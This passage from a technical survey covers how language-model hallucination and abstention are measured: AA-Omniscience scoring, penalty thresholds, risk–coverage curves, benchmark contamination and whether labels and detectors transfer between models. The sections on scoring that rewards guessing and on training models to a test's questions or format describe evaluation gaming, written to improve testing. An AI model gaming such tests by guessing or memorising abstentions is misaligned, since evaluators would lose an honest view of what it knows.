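| Accuracy (right / all questions) | 60% | 45% | 0% |
| Coverage (answered / all questions) | 90% | 55% | 0% |
| Error among answered (wrong / answered) | 33% | 18% | undefined |
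| Net score (right − wrong, per 100 questions) | 30 | 35 | 0 |
| Hallucination rate (wrong / all non-correct replies) | 75% | 18% | 0% |

X has the highest accuracy, Y the highest net score and Z the lowest hallucination rate. Z's hallucination rate is zero because it never answers, and a program that always printed "I don't know" would get the same rate.

The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. If X answered its ten remaining questions and got them all right, its accuracy would go up to 70%, but its hallucination rate would go from 75% to 100%, because its only non-correct replies would be wrong answers. Any model that answers everything and makes at least one mistake has a rate of 100%. The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one, not how often users will see a wrong answer, which for X is 30% of the time.

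A real model has come close to Z's result. Before a revision in October 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about one billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, at 1%. The next lowest was 12%. A model that small can't store many of the specialist facts in the test, so it probably abstained on almost everything.

### The price of a wrong answer

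Accuracy and the net score are two cases of a more general, cost-weighted score:

score = right answers − L × wrong answers,

where L is the penalty for an error. Accuracy sets L to 0 and the net score sets it to 1. If a model has a probability p of being right, answering earns it p − (1 − p) × L on average, and abstaining earns 0. It should therefore answer when

p > L / (1 + L).

If wrong answers carry no penalty, a model should answer whenever it has any chance of being right. With a penalty of 1, answering is worthwhile only above 50% confidence. The threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 and 90% with a penalty of 9.

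| Penalty for an error | Answer if confidence exceeds | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60 | 45 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 45 | 40 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 30 | 35 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | −30 | 15 | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | −210 | −45 | 0 |

X is the best of the three if the penalty is below 0.75, Y if it is between 0.75 and 4.5, and Z if it is above 4.5. No single penalty suits every use. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift.

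Some tests give credit for abstaining instead of penalizing errors. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention t, a model should answer when its confidence exceeds t. With t at 0.75, X gets 67.5 points, Y 78.75 and Z 75, the same order as with a penalty of 3.

### AA-Omniscience

The net score and the hallucination rate in the first table come from AA-Omniscience, a test by the company Artificial Analysis. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. A program based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and revised or removed ambiguous ones. The team used several companies' models to check that the rest were hard enough. One question asks which county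 contained the 79-acre farm in a 1963 Arkansas court case.

The models have no access to search. The prompt asks for the answer alone and says that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but it doesn't state the penalty. Another model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of replies in these four classes, then

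net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a).

When the test came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. The other 33 gave more wrong answers than right ones. The table shows four of the 36, plus Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released soon afterwards. The net scores marked "about" are calculated from the other two columns.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
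|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 88% | 13 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | just above 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | about −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | about −10 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku beat GPT-5 on net score with less than half as many right answers, because it guessed much less. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest net score, and The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributes its lead mainly to accuracy, which was 14 percentage points above Grok 4's. But *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* reports its hallucination rate, which was the highest of the five models. Someone choosing by hallucination rate would have picked Claude 4.5 Haiku instead.

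Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model like Z, which answers no questions and so has a net score of 0, would have come fourth out of 36. Every real model attempted at least 42% of the questions. The researchers suggest that a future version could lower the penalty for a wrong answer to 0.5. Z would still score 0, but more models would finish above it. The change would also put X ahead of Y.

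In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. It reports that this version has 3,000 questions. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score on the leaderboard, at 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%.

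These figures imply that Fable 5.1 answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, which gives it a hallucination rate of roughly 70%. Carbon got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Fable gives more correct answers than Carbon, but also far more wrong ones. With a penalty of 0.5 instead of 1, Fable would score about 57 and Carbon about 56, so Carbon's lead depends on how heavily errors are penalized.

The news report *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) gives a much lower rate for Carbon than the 11% on Artificial Analysis' own leaderboard. The 4.2% may be Argon's rate. It is also close to the share of all questions that Carbon got wrong, which is a different measure.

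Artificial Analysis also uses the test in its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine evaluations. Accuracy counts for 10% of the index and one minus the hallucination rate for 5%. On these two components, X would earn 7.3 points out of 15, Y 8.6 and Z 5. A model that abstained on every question would earn a third of the 15 points.

### What a single run can't show

Y's net score of 35 and hallucination rate of 18% don't show whether it was right to abstain on 45 questions, because neither formula depends on what Y would have said. Both scores would be the same if Y could have answered none of the 45 correctly, which would make every abstention right, or most of them, which would mean its users missed answers they wanted.

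A second run can show the difference. The tester asks the same questions in new conversations, but this time requires the model to give its best answer to every one. Suppose Y again gets 45 right out of the 55 questions it answered in the first run. Of the 45 it declined, it might now get 5 right, or 30.

Counting a question as known if Y answers it correctly in the forced run, the tester can calculate

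- over-abstention rate = abstentions on known questions / all known questions
- abstention precision = abstentions on unknown questions / all abstentions
- abstention recall = abstentions on unknown questions / all unknown questions
- abstention F1 = the harmonic mean of precision and recall
- balanced score = the average of accuracy on known questions and abstention recall.

| | Y gets 5 of the 45 right when forced | Y gets 30 of the 45 right when forced |
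|---|---|---|
| Known / unknown questions | 50 / 50 | 75 / 25 |
| Net score | 35 | 35 |
| Hallucination rate | 18% | 18% |
| Over-abstention rate | 10% | 40% |
| Abstention precision | 89% | 33% |
| Abstention recall | 80% | 60% |
| Abstention F1 | 84% | 43% |
| Balanced score | 85% | 60% |

In the first case, Y separates the questions it can answer from those it can't fairly well. In the second, two-thirds of its abstentions are on questions it could have answered. Precision falls when a model abstains too much, recall falls when it abstains too little, and F1 combines the two. The balanced score gives known and unknown questions equal weight, so a model that always answers or always abstains scores at most 50%.

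"Hallucination rate" can also refer to a different formula. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) counts a hallucination when a model answers when it should have abstained. As a share of the unknown questions, Y's rate would then be 20% in the first case and 40% in the second, instead of 18% in both. One of the paper's tests consists of 100 questions on which a model should always abstain, so Z would get a perfect score.

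In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, GPT-4o's over-abstention rate was at least 32%. The questions were multiple-choice, though, so some of the answers that count as known were probably lucky guesses.

Labels from a forced run, like any labels based on correct answers, are more reliable when the questions are open-ended and the model answers each one several times. The tester also has to check that the model answered, since some models decline even when the prompt forbids it. The tester should put these abstentions in a separate group, because counting them as wrong answers would label the questions unknown without evidence.

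### One model at several thresholds

X and Y could be the same model with different thresholds for answering. If X abstained on 35 more questions, 15 it had answered correctly and 20 it had answered incorrectly, its counts would match Y's. A more cautious prompt might be enough to cause this change. X's net score would then rise by 5 points, even though it knew no more than before and was no better at recognizing what it knew.

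Testers can avoid relying on a single threshold by collecting a confidence score with every answer and drawing a risk–coverage curve. They sort the answers from most to least confident, accept the first one, then the first two, and so on. At each step they record the coverage (the share of questions whose answers they have accepted) and the risk (the share of accepted answers that are wrong).

We can reuse the five birthplaces from the AUROC example. The model got those with confidence 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 right, and those with 0.6 and 0.2 wrong.

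| Accept answers with confidence of at least | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 33% |
| 0.4 | 80% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 40% |

A user who can't accept any errors could have the model answer 40% of the questions. If the confidence scores had ranked the three known birthplaces highest, the model could answer 60%. If the scores were unrelated to correctness, the risk would be about 40% at every level of coverage, so abstaining more would only make the model less useful.

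The average risk over the curve is 0.20 here, compared with 0.13 for a perfect ordering and about 0.40 for a random one. A model that makes fewer errors has a lower curve even if its confidence scores are useless, so to measure self-knowledge the tester has to compare the curve with the perfect and random ones for the same model, or report AUROC beside it.

A curve also makes X and Y easier to interpret. If X discarded 35 answers at random, a third of the remaining 55 would still be wrong. To reduce that share to 18%, X would need some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and the curve would show whether it has that ability.

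### The share of unknown questions

Most of these scores change with the mix of questions even if the model behaves the same way. Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of the questions it knows and abstains on the other 10%. On questions it doesn't know, it abstains 80% of the time and answers wrongly 20%. This is Y in the first of the two cases above. The table shows its scores on three sets of 100 questions.

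| | 20 unknown | 50 unknown | 80 unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72% | 45% | 18% |
| Error among answered | 5% | 18% | 47% |
| Net score | 68 | 35 | 2 |
| Hallucination rate | 14% | 18% | 20% |
| Abstention precision | 67% | 89% | 97% |
| Abstention F1 | 73% | 84% | 88% |
| Balanced score | 85% | 85% | 85% |

As the share of unknown questions grows, the model's net score falls and its abstention F1 rises. On the hardest set, its F1 is 88%, but a model that always abstains would score 89%, because four in five of its abstentions would be right and it would abstain on every unknown question. A high F1 therefore means little without this baseline, which is 2u / (1 + u), where u is the share of unknown questions.

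Only abstention recall, accuracy on known questions and their average stay the same, and only if the new questions are like the old ones. A harder set may contain more half-known facts or more obscure names, which the model may treat differently. *Know2Guess*' reliability score isn't stable in this way because it counts every question equally and about 80% of them are answerable.

The same problem affects comparisons between models on one set of questions. One model may not know the answers to half the questions, while a weaker one may not know four-fifths, so the weaker model starts with an advantage on F1 and a disadvantage on net score. AA-Omniscience uses questions chosen for their difficulty, so net scores near zero in 2025 partly reflected that choice. When Artificial Analysis removed the easier questions for version 1.1, most models' net scores fell, which the company attributes to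 the change in questions.

### What counts as an abstention

Every score so far depends on the tester recognising abstentions. Checking answers against a list of phrases is easy, but it misses abstentions with unusual wording. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* avoids this by telling models to begin an abstention with a fixed word. This makes abstentions easy to detect, but a model that writes "I don't know" without the word counts as having answered, so the score partly measures how well the model follows the format.

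Model judges handle varied wording better. Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash because it agreed with human graders more closely than three other models, including GPT-5. Even good judges make enough mistakes to affect close comparisons. AbstentionBench's judge, for instance, disagreed with human labels 12% of the time. If a judge mistook one abstention in ten for a wrong answer, X's net score would fall from 30 to 29. Y's would fall further, from 35 to 30.5, because Y abstains more often, and its lead would shrink from 5 points to 1.5.

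*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) also notes that right answers can be marked wrong when the answer key is incomplete. Each such answer lowers the net score even more, by two points, one for the missing credit and one for the penalty.

Hedged answers are hard to classify. AA-Omniscience's instructions to its judge include an example in which a model is asked who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy. The model replies that it doesn't know but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The instructions class this reply as not attempted, although Ginet is the right answer. A reply that hedged in the same way but named only Goldman would presumably get the same grade. A model can therefore guess without penalty as long as it first says that it doesn't know. That seems fair if users notice the warning, but some will remember only the name.

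Partial answers cause a similar difficulty because, like abstentions, they add zero to the net score and lower the hallucination rate. The judge's instructions are also not fully consistent about which answers are partial. "100.2 million" counts as correct when the recorded answer is 100 million, but "28.1 million" counts as partial when the recorded answer is 28 million.

The instructions also count any refusal as not attempted, so policy refusals lower the hallucination rate too. A separate class for policy refusals would prevent this.

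Testers can deal with hedging by asking the model for a best answer and a probability for every question. They can then grade the answers, apply any confidence threshold and draw the risk–coverage curve from a single run. But this measures the model's stated confidence, which may not match how often it abstains in ordinary use, so it can't replace a run in which the model is free to decline.

### How scoring can reward guessing

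Developers use test scores to compare models and to decide which training methods to keep, so a scoring rule can affect how later models behave. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* bases its argument on this effect. A model that learns to predict text will have seen many facts only once or never, such as an obscure person's birthday, and it will tend to guess plausible answers when asked about them. Further training could teach it to abstain, but a test without a penalty for errors favours a model that guesses.

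Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential evaluations and found that nearly all of them grade this way. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same argument and names eight such tests, including the science test GPQA, the programming test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues give an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

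They also tested whether scoring could discourage a developer from reducing hallucinations. Four models answered the SimpleQA questions normally and then with a consistency check, in which the model answers twice, compares the two answers and abstains if they disagree. Each cell in the table gives the score without the check, then with it. In the last column, the prompt also stated the scoring rule.

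| Model | Accuracy | Net score | Net score, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 14 → 17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy and raised every model's net score. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it, even though it removed many false answers.

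Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule in the question so that a model can adjust how often it abstains. In the experiment, stating the rule raised all four net scores even without the check (Grok 4's rose from 2 to 22), which gives the proposal some support. But the check also improved net scores when the models didn't know the rule, so the penalty rewards the check even if the rule isn't stated.

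With an open rubric, the check also slightly raised accuracy when errors carried no penalty. In that setting, the prompt had told the models never to abstain, so the researchers used a different procedure, in which the model picked the better of its two answers. The gain therefore doesn't show that abstaining had stopped lowering accuracy.

The models also adjusted too little. When the stated penalty was 3 or 9, all four abstained more, but their scores without the check were still negative, so Z would have scored higher than all of them. They answered questions on which they were much less reliable than the stated rule required.

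Kalai and colleagues argue that accuracy can't reach 100%, even if better models make fewer mistakes under any scoring rule, because some questions have no answer that a model could find. Abstaining is the only way to avoid errors on those questions. They also argue that the few specialised hallucination tests that exist have little influence when most prominent tests reward guessing, so they want the prominent tests to change.

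Open rubrics also have a drawback, which the 2026 paper acknowledges. People rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before it answers, so a test that leaves the rule unstated is closer to ordinary use. Such a test can also show whether a model recognises that an error about a lift's weight limit matters more than one about an acronym. Not every test should penalise failed attempts. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) announcement argues that models should never make up factual answers, but that attempts that might fail are useful in tasks such as writing new software.

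The mathematical part of the argument is the strongest, because a model that maximises accuracy should always guess. There is weaker evidence that this incentive explains how current models behave. The experiment shows that scoring by accuracy would count against a useful technique, but not that any developer dropped one for that reason. Accuracy-based tests may encourage guessing, but they evidently leave developers a good deal of choice, since companies facing the same public tests have produced models as different as Claude 4.5 Haiku, with a hallucination rate of 26%, and GPT-5, with 81%.

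## How contamination distorts the measurement

Developers can train a model on test questions, either on purpose or because the questions appear in the web text they collect. This contamination raises the score on an ordinary test, because a model that has seen the answers gets more questions right. On a test of self-knowledge, it can raise or lower the score, depending on what leaks.

The most obvious thing to leak is the answers. Suppose a test includes 50 questions about events after a model's training cutoff and labels them all unknown, but later training teaches the model ten of the answers. A model with perfect self-knowledge would answer those ten correctly and abstain on the other 40. The test would count the ten correct answers as failures to abstain, so abstention recall would fall from 100% to 80%, whereas an ordinary accuracy test would add ten correct answers to the model's score.

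The format of a test can leak into the training data even if no answers do. If the training data contains many questions about invented murals and medals, each followed by "I don't know", a model may learn to give that reply to any question in the same style. It will then do well on new questions about invented things, even though its replies depend only on the style of the question.

A developer can also train a model on the questions in an abstention set and the replies that the test rewards. The model can then memorise which questions to decline. A high score on that set shows that the training worked, but not that the model can tell what it knows.

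### Which labels each leak damages

Leaked answers can make labels wrong when test builders fix them in advance for every model, as *Beyond "I Don't Know" (2026)* says SelfAware, AbstentionBench and similar sets do. Questions about invented names avoid this problem because there is no answer to learn. Other unanswerable questions can become answerable over time. According to *RefusalBench*, two of the sets that AbstentionBench draws on, KUQ and Known Unknowns, include questions about future events and unsolved problems. Once the event happens or someone solves the problem, the label is wrong, even if nobody leaked the test.

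FreshQA's labels go out of date faster. Kirichenko and colleagues label a question unanswerable if its answer has changed since the latest training cutoff. That makes sense for the models they tested, but a newer model may have learned the new answer, and a tester who reuses the old label will penalise it for answering correctly.

Making new labels for each model avoids this problem. If the model has learned a leaked answer, it will give that answer when sampled, and the rule will label the question known. Labels based on agreement adjust in the same way, and so do trained predictors if the tester retrains them on the new model's results.

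Fresh labels can't correct for the other two leaks, because those change when the model abstains rather than what it knows. In the Idk dataset, for example, Cheng and colleagues labelled 55% of the TriviaQA questions unknown for Llama-2-7b-chat. A stronger model trained on that dataset could learn to decline questions that it can answer. Measured against fresh labels, this would correctly count as over-abstention, and the model's score would fall. But if a model trained on the dataset lacked the same facts as Llama 2, its memorised abstentions would match its fresh labels and look like self-knowledge.

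Learned abstentions can also spoil the fresh labels, unless the tester requires an answer during labelling.

A format leak helps a model most when the known and unknown questions look different, as they do in sets that combine real questions with synthetic ones. If the known and unknown questions come from the same collection, a model that declines a whole style of question will also decline some it can answer, which will show up as a higher over-abstention rate.

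### Models trained to abstain

CoCoNot, one of the abstention datasets in AbstentionBench, has a separate set of training questions. These are part of the documented training data for Tülu 3, a series of open models built on Llama 3.1. Training on them can raise Tülu 3's score on the test questions, even if it never trained on the test questions themselves, because the two sets contain the same kind of question.

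Kirichenko and colleagues measured how Tülu's abstention changed at each stage of training. It generally improved while the model learned to imitate example replies and then to produce replies that people prefer. But abstention on questions with missing context dropped sharply during the imitation stage, perhaps because the training data contained few such questions. Abstention also fell in the last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could verify.

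This pattern suggests that Tülu learned to abstain on particular kinds of questions rather than whenever it lacked an answer. But the comparison doesn't isolate CoCoNot's effect, which would require a version of Tülu trained on everything except CoCoNot.

Other evidence suggests that even a small leak could matter. Luo and colleagues changed how often models abstained by rewriting 2.5% of the training examples. They also cite earlier work showing that abstention learned through fine-tuning often fails to carry over to other subjects, so a model trained on an abstention set may score much better there than elsewhere.

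A test's format can affect the score even when the questions are new to the model. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* describes a model trained to write "I don't know" in a box when it can't solve a problem. The researchers tested it on 8,220 AbstentionBench prompts, about 45% of them unanswerable. Every prompt repeated the instructions from training, including a sentence about how much an abstention was worth, and only the exact boxed phrase counted as an abstention. This is a reasonable test of the training method, but the result may not hold for users who type an ordinary question. Running the same questions without the instructions would show how much the model depends on them.

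*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated (2026)* measured the effect of answer format by removing the right answers to some questions in QuALITY, a reading comprehension test, and counting how often models chose one of the remaining answers anyway. The rate ranged from 17% to 100%. When the list included a "none" option, the range fell to 10–56%, but ten of the eleven models also abstained more often on questions that still had a right answer. A model that has practised on tests with such an option may have learned when to choose it, so its score could partly reflect that practice.

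### High-risk and low-risk questions in Know2Guess

Meng and colleagues looked for signs of contamination by tagging each answerable question in *Know2Guess* as low, medium or high risk. The tags depend on how the source phrases the question, how well known the subject is and how predictable the answer's form is. Of the 867 answerable test questions, 194 are low risk, 142 medium and 531 high. If leaks helped the models, the models should do better on the high-risk questions than on similar low-risk ones.

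To make the high-risk and low-risk groups similar, the researchers matched questions by subject, question type and "zone". The zones divide the answerable questions into better-known facts, less-known facts and altered questions. The researchers could match only ten questions in each group on all three. They also tried looser matching, which allowed larger groups. The table shows accuracy on high-risk questions minus accuracy on low-risk ones, in percentage points.

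| Model | Matched on all three (10 per group) | Subject only (105 per group) | Zone only (59 per group) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | +10 | +9 | −10 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | −10 | +9 | +42 |
| Llama-3-8B | +10 | +11 | +19 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | +24 | +7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −10 | +19 | −2 |
| FLAN-T5-XL | 0 | −3 | −80 |

Each group in the first column has ten questions, so a difference of 10 points is a single question. With so few questions, the result also depends on which ones are chosen. When the researchers stopped matching by question type but kept ten questions per group, Mistral's difference changed from −10 to +10.

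The larger groups give less noisy results, but they contain different kinds of question. FLAN-T5-XL got 45% of all the low-risk questions right and 2% of the high-risk ones, the opposite of what a leak would produce. It also scored 73% on the commonsense part of the test and 2% on trivia, so the low-risk group probably contains more commonsense questions. Matching the questions by subject removes nearly all of the difference, which supports this explanation.

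Meng and colleagues conclude that the differences reflect the mix of questions, not a stable effect of contamination. A larger sample wouldn't settle whether contamination has an effect, because the tags are guesses based on features of the questions, such as how well known the subject is, not records of what the models read in training. Models learn well-known facts from ordinary text, so they could do better on high-risk questions without having seen the test.

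The analysis also covers only one kind of leak. It measures accuracy and leaves out the synthetic questions, so it can't show whether a model has learned to abstain whenever a question is written in their style. This second kind of leak is the more serious risk for *Know2Guess*, because a simple classifier could identify the synthetic questions from their wording.

### Public and private questions in AA-Omniscience

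A cleaner comparison uses questions that differ only in whether developers could have seen them. Jackson and colleagues published 600 of AA-Omniscience's original 6,000 questions and kept the rest private. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis compared the net scores of 86 models on public and private questions. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.991, and the models scored an average of 0.2 points lower on the public questions.

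If many models had memorised the public questions, they would have scored higher on them. The average difference therefore rules out a large, widespread leak of those questions at the time of the comparison. The correlation of 0.991 is weaker evidence, because it would be the same if every model had gained ten points on the public questions.

Neither the average difference nor the correlation can rule out contamination in a particular model. If one model had scored 17 points higher on the public questions and the others had shown no difference, the average would have moved by only 0.2 points. If the models' net scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, for example, a correlation of 0.991 still allows typical discrepancies of about 3 points between a model's two scores. A tester who suspects a leak has to compare the suspected model's two scores, and a small difference could be due to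 chance.

The timing also limits what the comparison shows. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 leaves out the 600 questions published with the original version. Its public questions were therefore probably new to the public when the company compared the two parts in October 2026, and the 86 models would have had little or no chance to train on them. If so, the result is most useful as a baseline. It shows that the two parts are about equally hard, so if a later model does much better on the public part, a leak is a likely explanation.

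Some of the agreement may also come from how the company chose the public questions. Jackson and colleagues selected the original ones so that models would score about the same on them as on the full set, and the company may have done the same for version 1.1.

The comparison also can't detect anything that raises scores equally on the public and private parts. The questions come from published documents, and fewer than 2% of the original questions concern information that first became available in 2025, so many models were probably trained on some of the documents. Learning facts from them is legitimate, since the test is meant to measure such knowledge. But if a developer gave the documents extra weight in training because the test uses them, both scores would rise, and the model would seem to know more about these fields than it does.

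Training a model on the test's format would also distort the measurement. The original prompt and grading instructions are public, so a developer could train a model to abstain more often under that prompt. GPT-5 also wrote and revised the original questions, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this might favour models from the same family.

### Removing questions that most models can answer

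Some of the easy questions that version 1.1 leaves out may have become easy because they leaked, and others because the facts are widely available. Removing them makes the test harder, but it also changes what the scores mean.

Suppose models A and B answer the same 100 questions. A gets 60 right and 20 wrong, and B gets 55 right and 25 wrong. Both abstain on the other 20. The tester then removes 30 questions that most models can answer. A got all 30 of these right, and B got 25 right and 5 wrong.

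| | A before | B before | A and B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong / abstains | 60 / 20 / 20 | 55 / 25 / 20 | 30 / 20 / 20 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 55% | 43% |
| Net score | 40 | 30 | 14 |
| Hallucination rate | 50% | 56% | 50% |

Neither model has changed, but their accuracy and net scores have fallen. A's advantage has disappeared because it came entirely from the questions that the tester removed. B's hallucination rate has fallen because its five errors on easy questions no longer count.

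Scores on the shorter test show how models handle facts that most models at the time did not know. They are less useful for measuring whether a model wrongly declines common questions, because few of those remain. A low score also no longer means that the model knows little in general.

Artificial Analysis warns that scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable, so a tester who wants to measure progress has to run old and new models on the same version. Even then, the choice of questions can favour new models. If the tester removes questions that today's models know the answers to, those models lose credit for them, while a later model that knows different things may lose less.

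### Defences

Keeping questions private is the most direct defence against memorised answers. When Artificial Analysis (2026) updated its Intelligence Index in September, it gave more weight to tests with held-out questions "to prevent gaming". But testers have to send their questions to a company to test a model that runs on its servers, so secrecy also depends on what the company does with them. Private questions are also harder for outsiders to check. The audit that found telltale wording in *Know2Guess* relied on access to the questions.

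Meng and colleagues propose combining a public set for development and auditing with a hidden test. A trusted organisation would regularly refresh the hidden test from recent sources and publish each version after a delay. The delay would let outsiders examine old questions without exposing current ones, although a model could still learn the format from the published versions. Developers would describe their training data, and testers would report public and hidden scores separately.

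Fresh invented names have a similar limitation. Once a paper about hallucinations mentions *Penapis lusitanica*, a model trained on that paper can learn that the animal is invented. Jung and Gonen provide a procedure for generating names, so a tester doesn't have to reuse old ones. But every batch comes from the same procedure, and a model trained on one batch might learn to recognise the next by its style.

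Answers to questions about events after a model's release can't leak into a downloaded copy, but such questions accumulate slowly. Pęzik and colleagues ended up with about seven usable questions per week, so collecting 200 would take more than six months. By then, the tester may want to evaluate a newer model that was trained on some of the answers. A model can also learn to abstain whenever a question mentions a recent date.

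Testers can check for memorised questions by giving a model the first half of a published question and asking it to continue. If it reproduces the rest word for word, it has probably seen the question. Failing to reproduce it is weaker evidence that the model hasn't seen it, because training on an example can change how a model replies without making it able to recite the example. Reciting a question also doesn't show that the model learned to abstain on it. If the developer has published the training data, searching it for the test questions and similar question sets is more reliable.

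None of these methods directly tests whether a model is responding to the format. A tester can check this by swapping the styles, writing questions about famous things like the synthetic ones and questions about invented things like ordinary trivia. If a model can normally name the painter of the Sistine Chapel ceiling but says "I don't know" when the question is worded like the one about the Alderport mural, it is responding to the wording rather than to what it knows.

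## Whether results carry over to other models and subjects

Tests of self-knowledge take a lot of work to build, so researchers often reuse parts of them. They score a new model with labels made for an older one, or run a detector on questions unlike those it was trained on. People also choose a model for legal work because it did well on a test on another subject. Labels, detectors and model rankings carry over to different degrees, so the evidence for each has to be weighed separately.

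### Reusing one model's labels

Suppose models A and B each know the answers to 60 of the same 100 questions, and on 80 of the 100, either both know the answer or neither does.

| | B knows | B does not know |
|---|---|---|
| A knows | 50 | 10 |
| A does not know | 10 | 30 |

B has perfect self-knowledge. It answers the 60 questions it knows and abstains on the other 40. If a tester scores it with A's labels, 40 questions count as unknown and B answers 10 of them, so it appears to answer 25% of the questions it doesn't know. B declines 10 of the 60 questions that count as known, which looks like an over-abstention rate of 17%. Its balanced score is 79% when it should be 100%.

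Real models differ by similar amounts. Simhi and colleagues tested three open models and counted a question as known if a model got it right six times out of six. For each pair of models, they divided the number of questions both knew by the number at least one knew. The result was about 0.82 on TriviaQA and 0.64 on Natural Questions, compared with 50/70, or 0.71, in the example. These ratios and the counts for each model imply that if a tester used Llama 3.1 8B's labels for Gemma 2 9B on TriviaQA, Gemma would get about 21% of the "unknown" questions right all six times and miss at least once on about 9% of the "known" ones. On Natural Questions, the figures would be about 13% and 17%.

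Labels based on an older model's answers are especially misleading for better models. If model A can answer 40 of 100 questions and model B can answer the same 40 plus 40 more, B will correctly answer two-thirds of the 60 questions labelled unknown. A newer model can therefore appear to guess when it should decline to answer, just because it has learned more.

The same mismatch is harmful when the labels are used for training, as with the Idk dataset. In the first example, A's labels would teach B to decline 10 questions it can answer and attempt 10 it can't.

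Some labels carry over to other models. A question about an invented mural has no answer for any model, and a label that marks a statement as true or false stays valid whichever model wrote the statement. Labels that record what one model knows need redoing for each new model.

### Generic and model-specific training data

Researchers train detectors, usually probes, to flag answers that are likely to be wrong. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) asked whether a detector's training data should come from the model it will monitor. They used Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the same three open models as in the comparison above.

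As in *HACK*, the researchers asked each model every question six times, then changed the prompt for the questions it had always got right. They called mistakes made after this change errors despite knowledge, and attributed an error to ignorance if all six original answers were wrong. The models made errors despite knowledge on 4% to 24% of the questions they had always got right, depending on the model, question set and prompt.

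Adding an instruction to answer factually corrected 9% to 51% of the errors the models made despite knowing the answer, but at most about 3% of the errors they made from ignorance. This supports the distinction between the two kinds of error, although part of the difference is built into the comparison, because the models had already answered the first group of questions correctly under another prompt.

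They then trained one kind of detector on each model's own right answers and the errors it made despite knowing the answer. They trained a second kind on generic data, which paired each question with its recorded answer and with a plausible wrong answer written by Mistral. The generic detector was always worse at identifying the errors a model made despite knowing the answer, and it did no better than chance at predicting Mistral's errors of this kind before Mistral had answered.

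The researchers attribute this result to the generic labels, which record whether an answer is true but not whether the model knows the right one. Most of the wrong answers in the generic data also came from a different model. A detector trained on them learns what happens inside a model when it reads someone else's mistake, which may differ from what happens when it makes its own. The experiment changed both the labels and the source of the wrong answers, so it doesn't show which matters more. The test also favoured the model-specific detector, which had trained on the same kind of error.

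*HACK*, the follow-up by Simhi and colleagues, repeats the finding on the same three models. It also finds little overlap between two models' errors, only 0.09 to 0.16 on the same scale as before, even among questions that both models knew.

Results for other models are more mixed. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, trained detectors on three Qwen3 models and Gemma 3 12B, using each model's own answers to TriviaQA questions. A detector generally did better on answers from its own model than on answers from the others. But on any given model's answers, the best detector was usually the one built on Qwen3 32B, the largest model.

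Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, found even less need for training data from the same model. They trained detectors on five models to flag made-up names, dates and citations in long replies. A detector's AUROC was usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower on another model's replies than on replies from its own model. A detector built on Mistral Small 24B did about equally well whether it was trained on Mistral's replies or on Llama 3.1 8B's.

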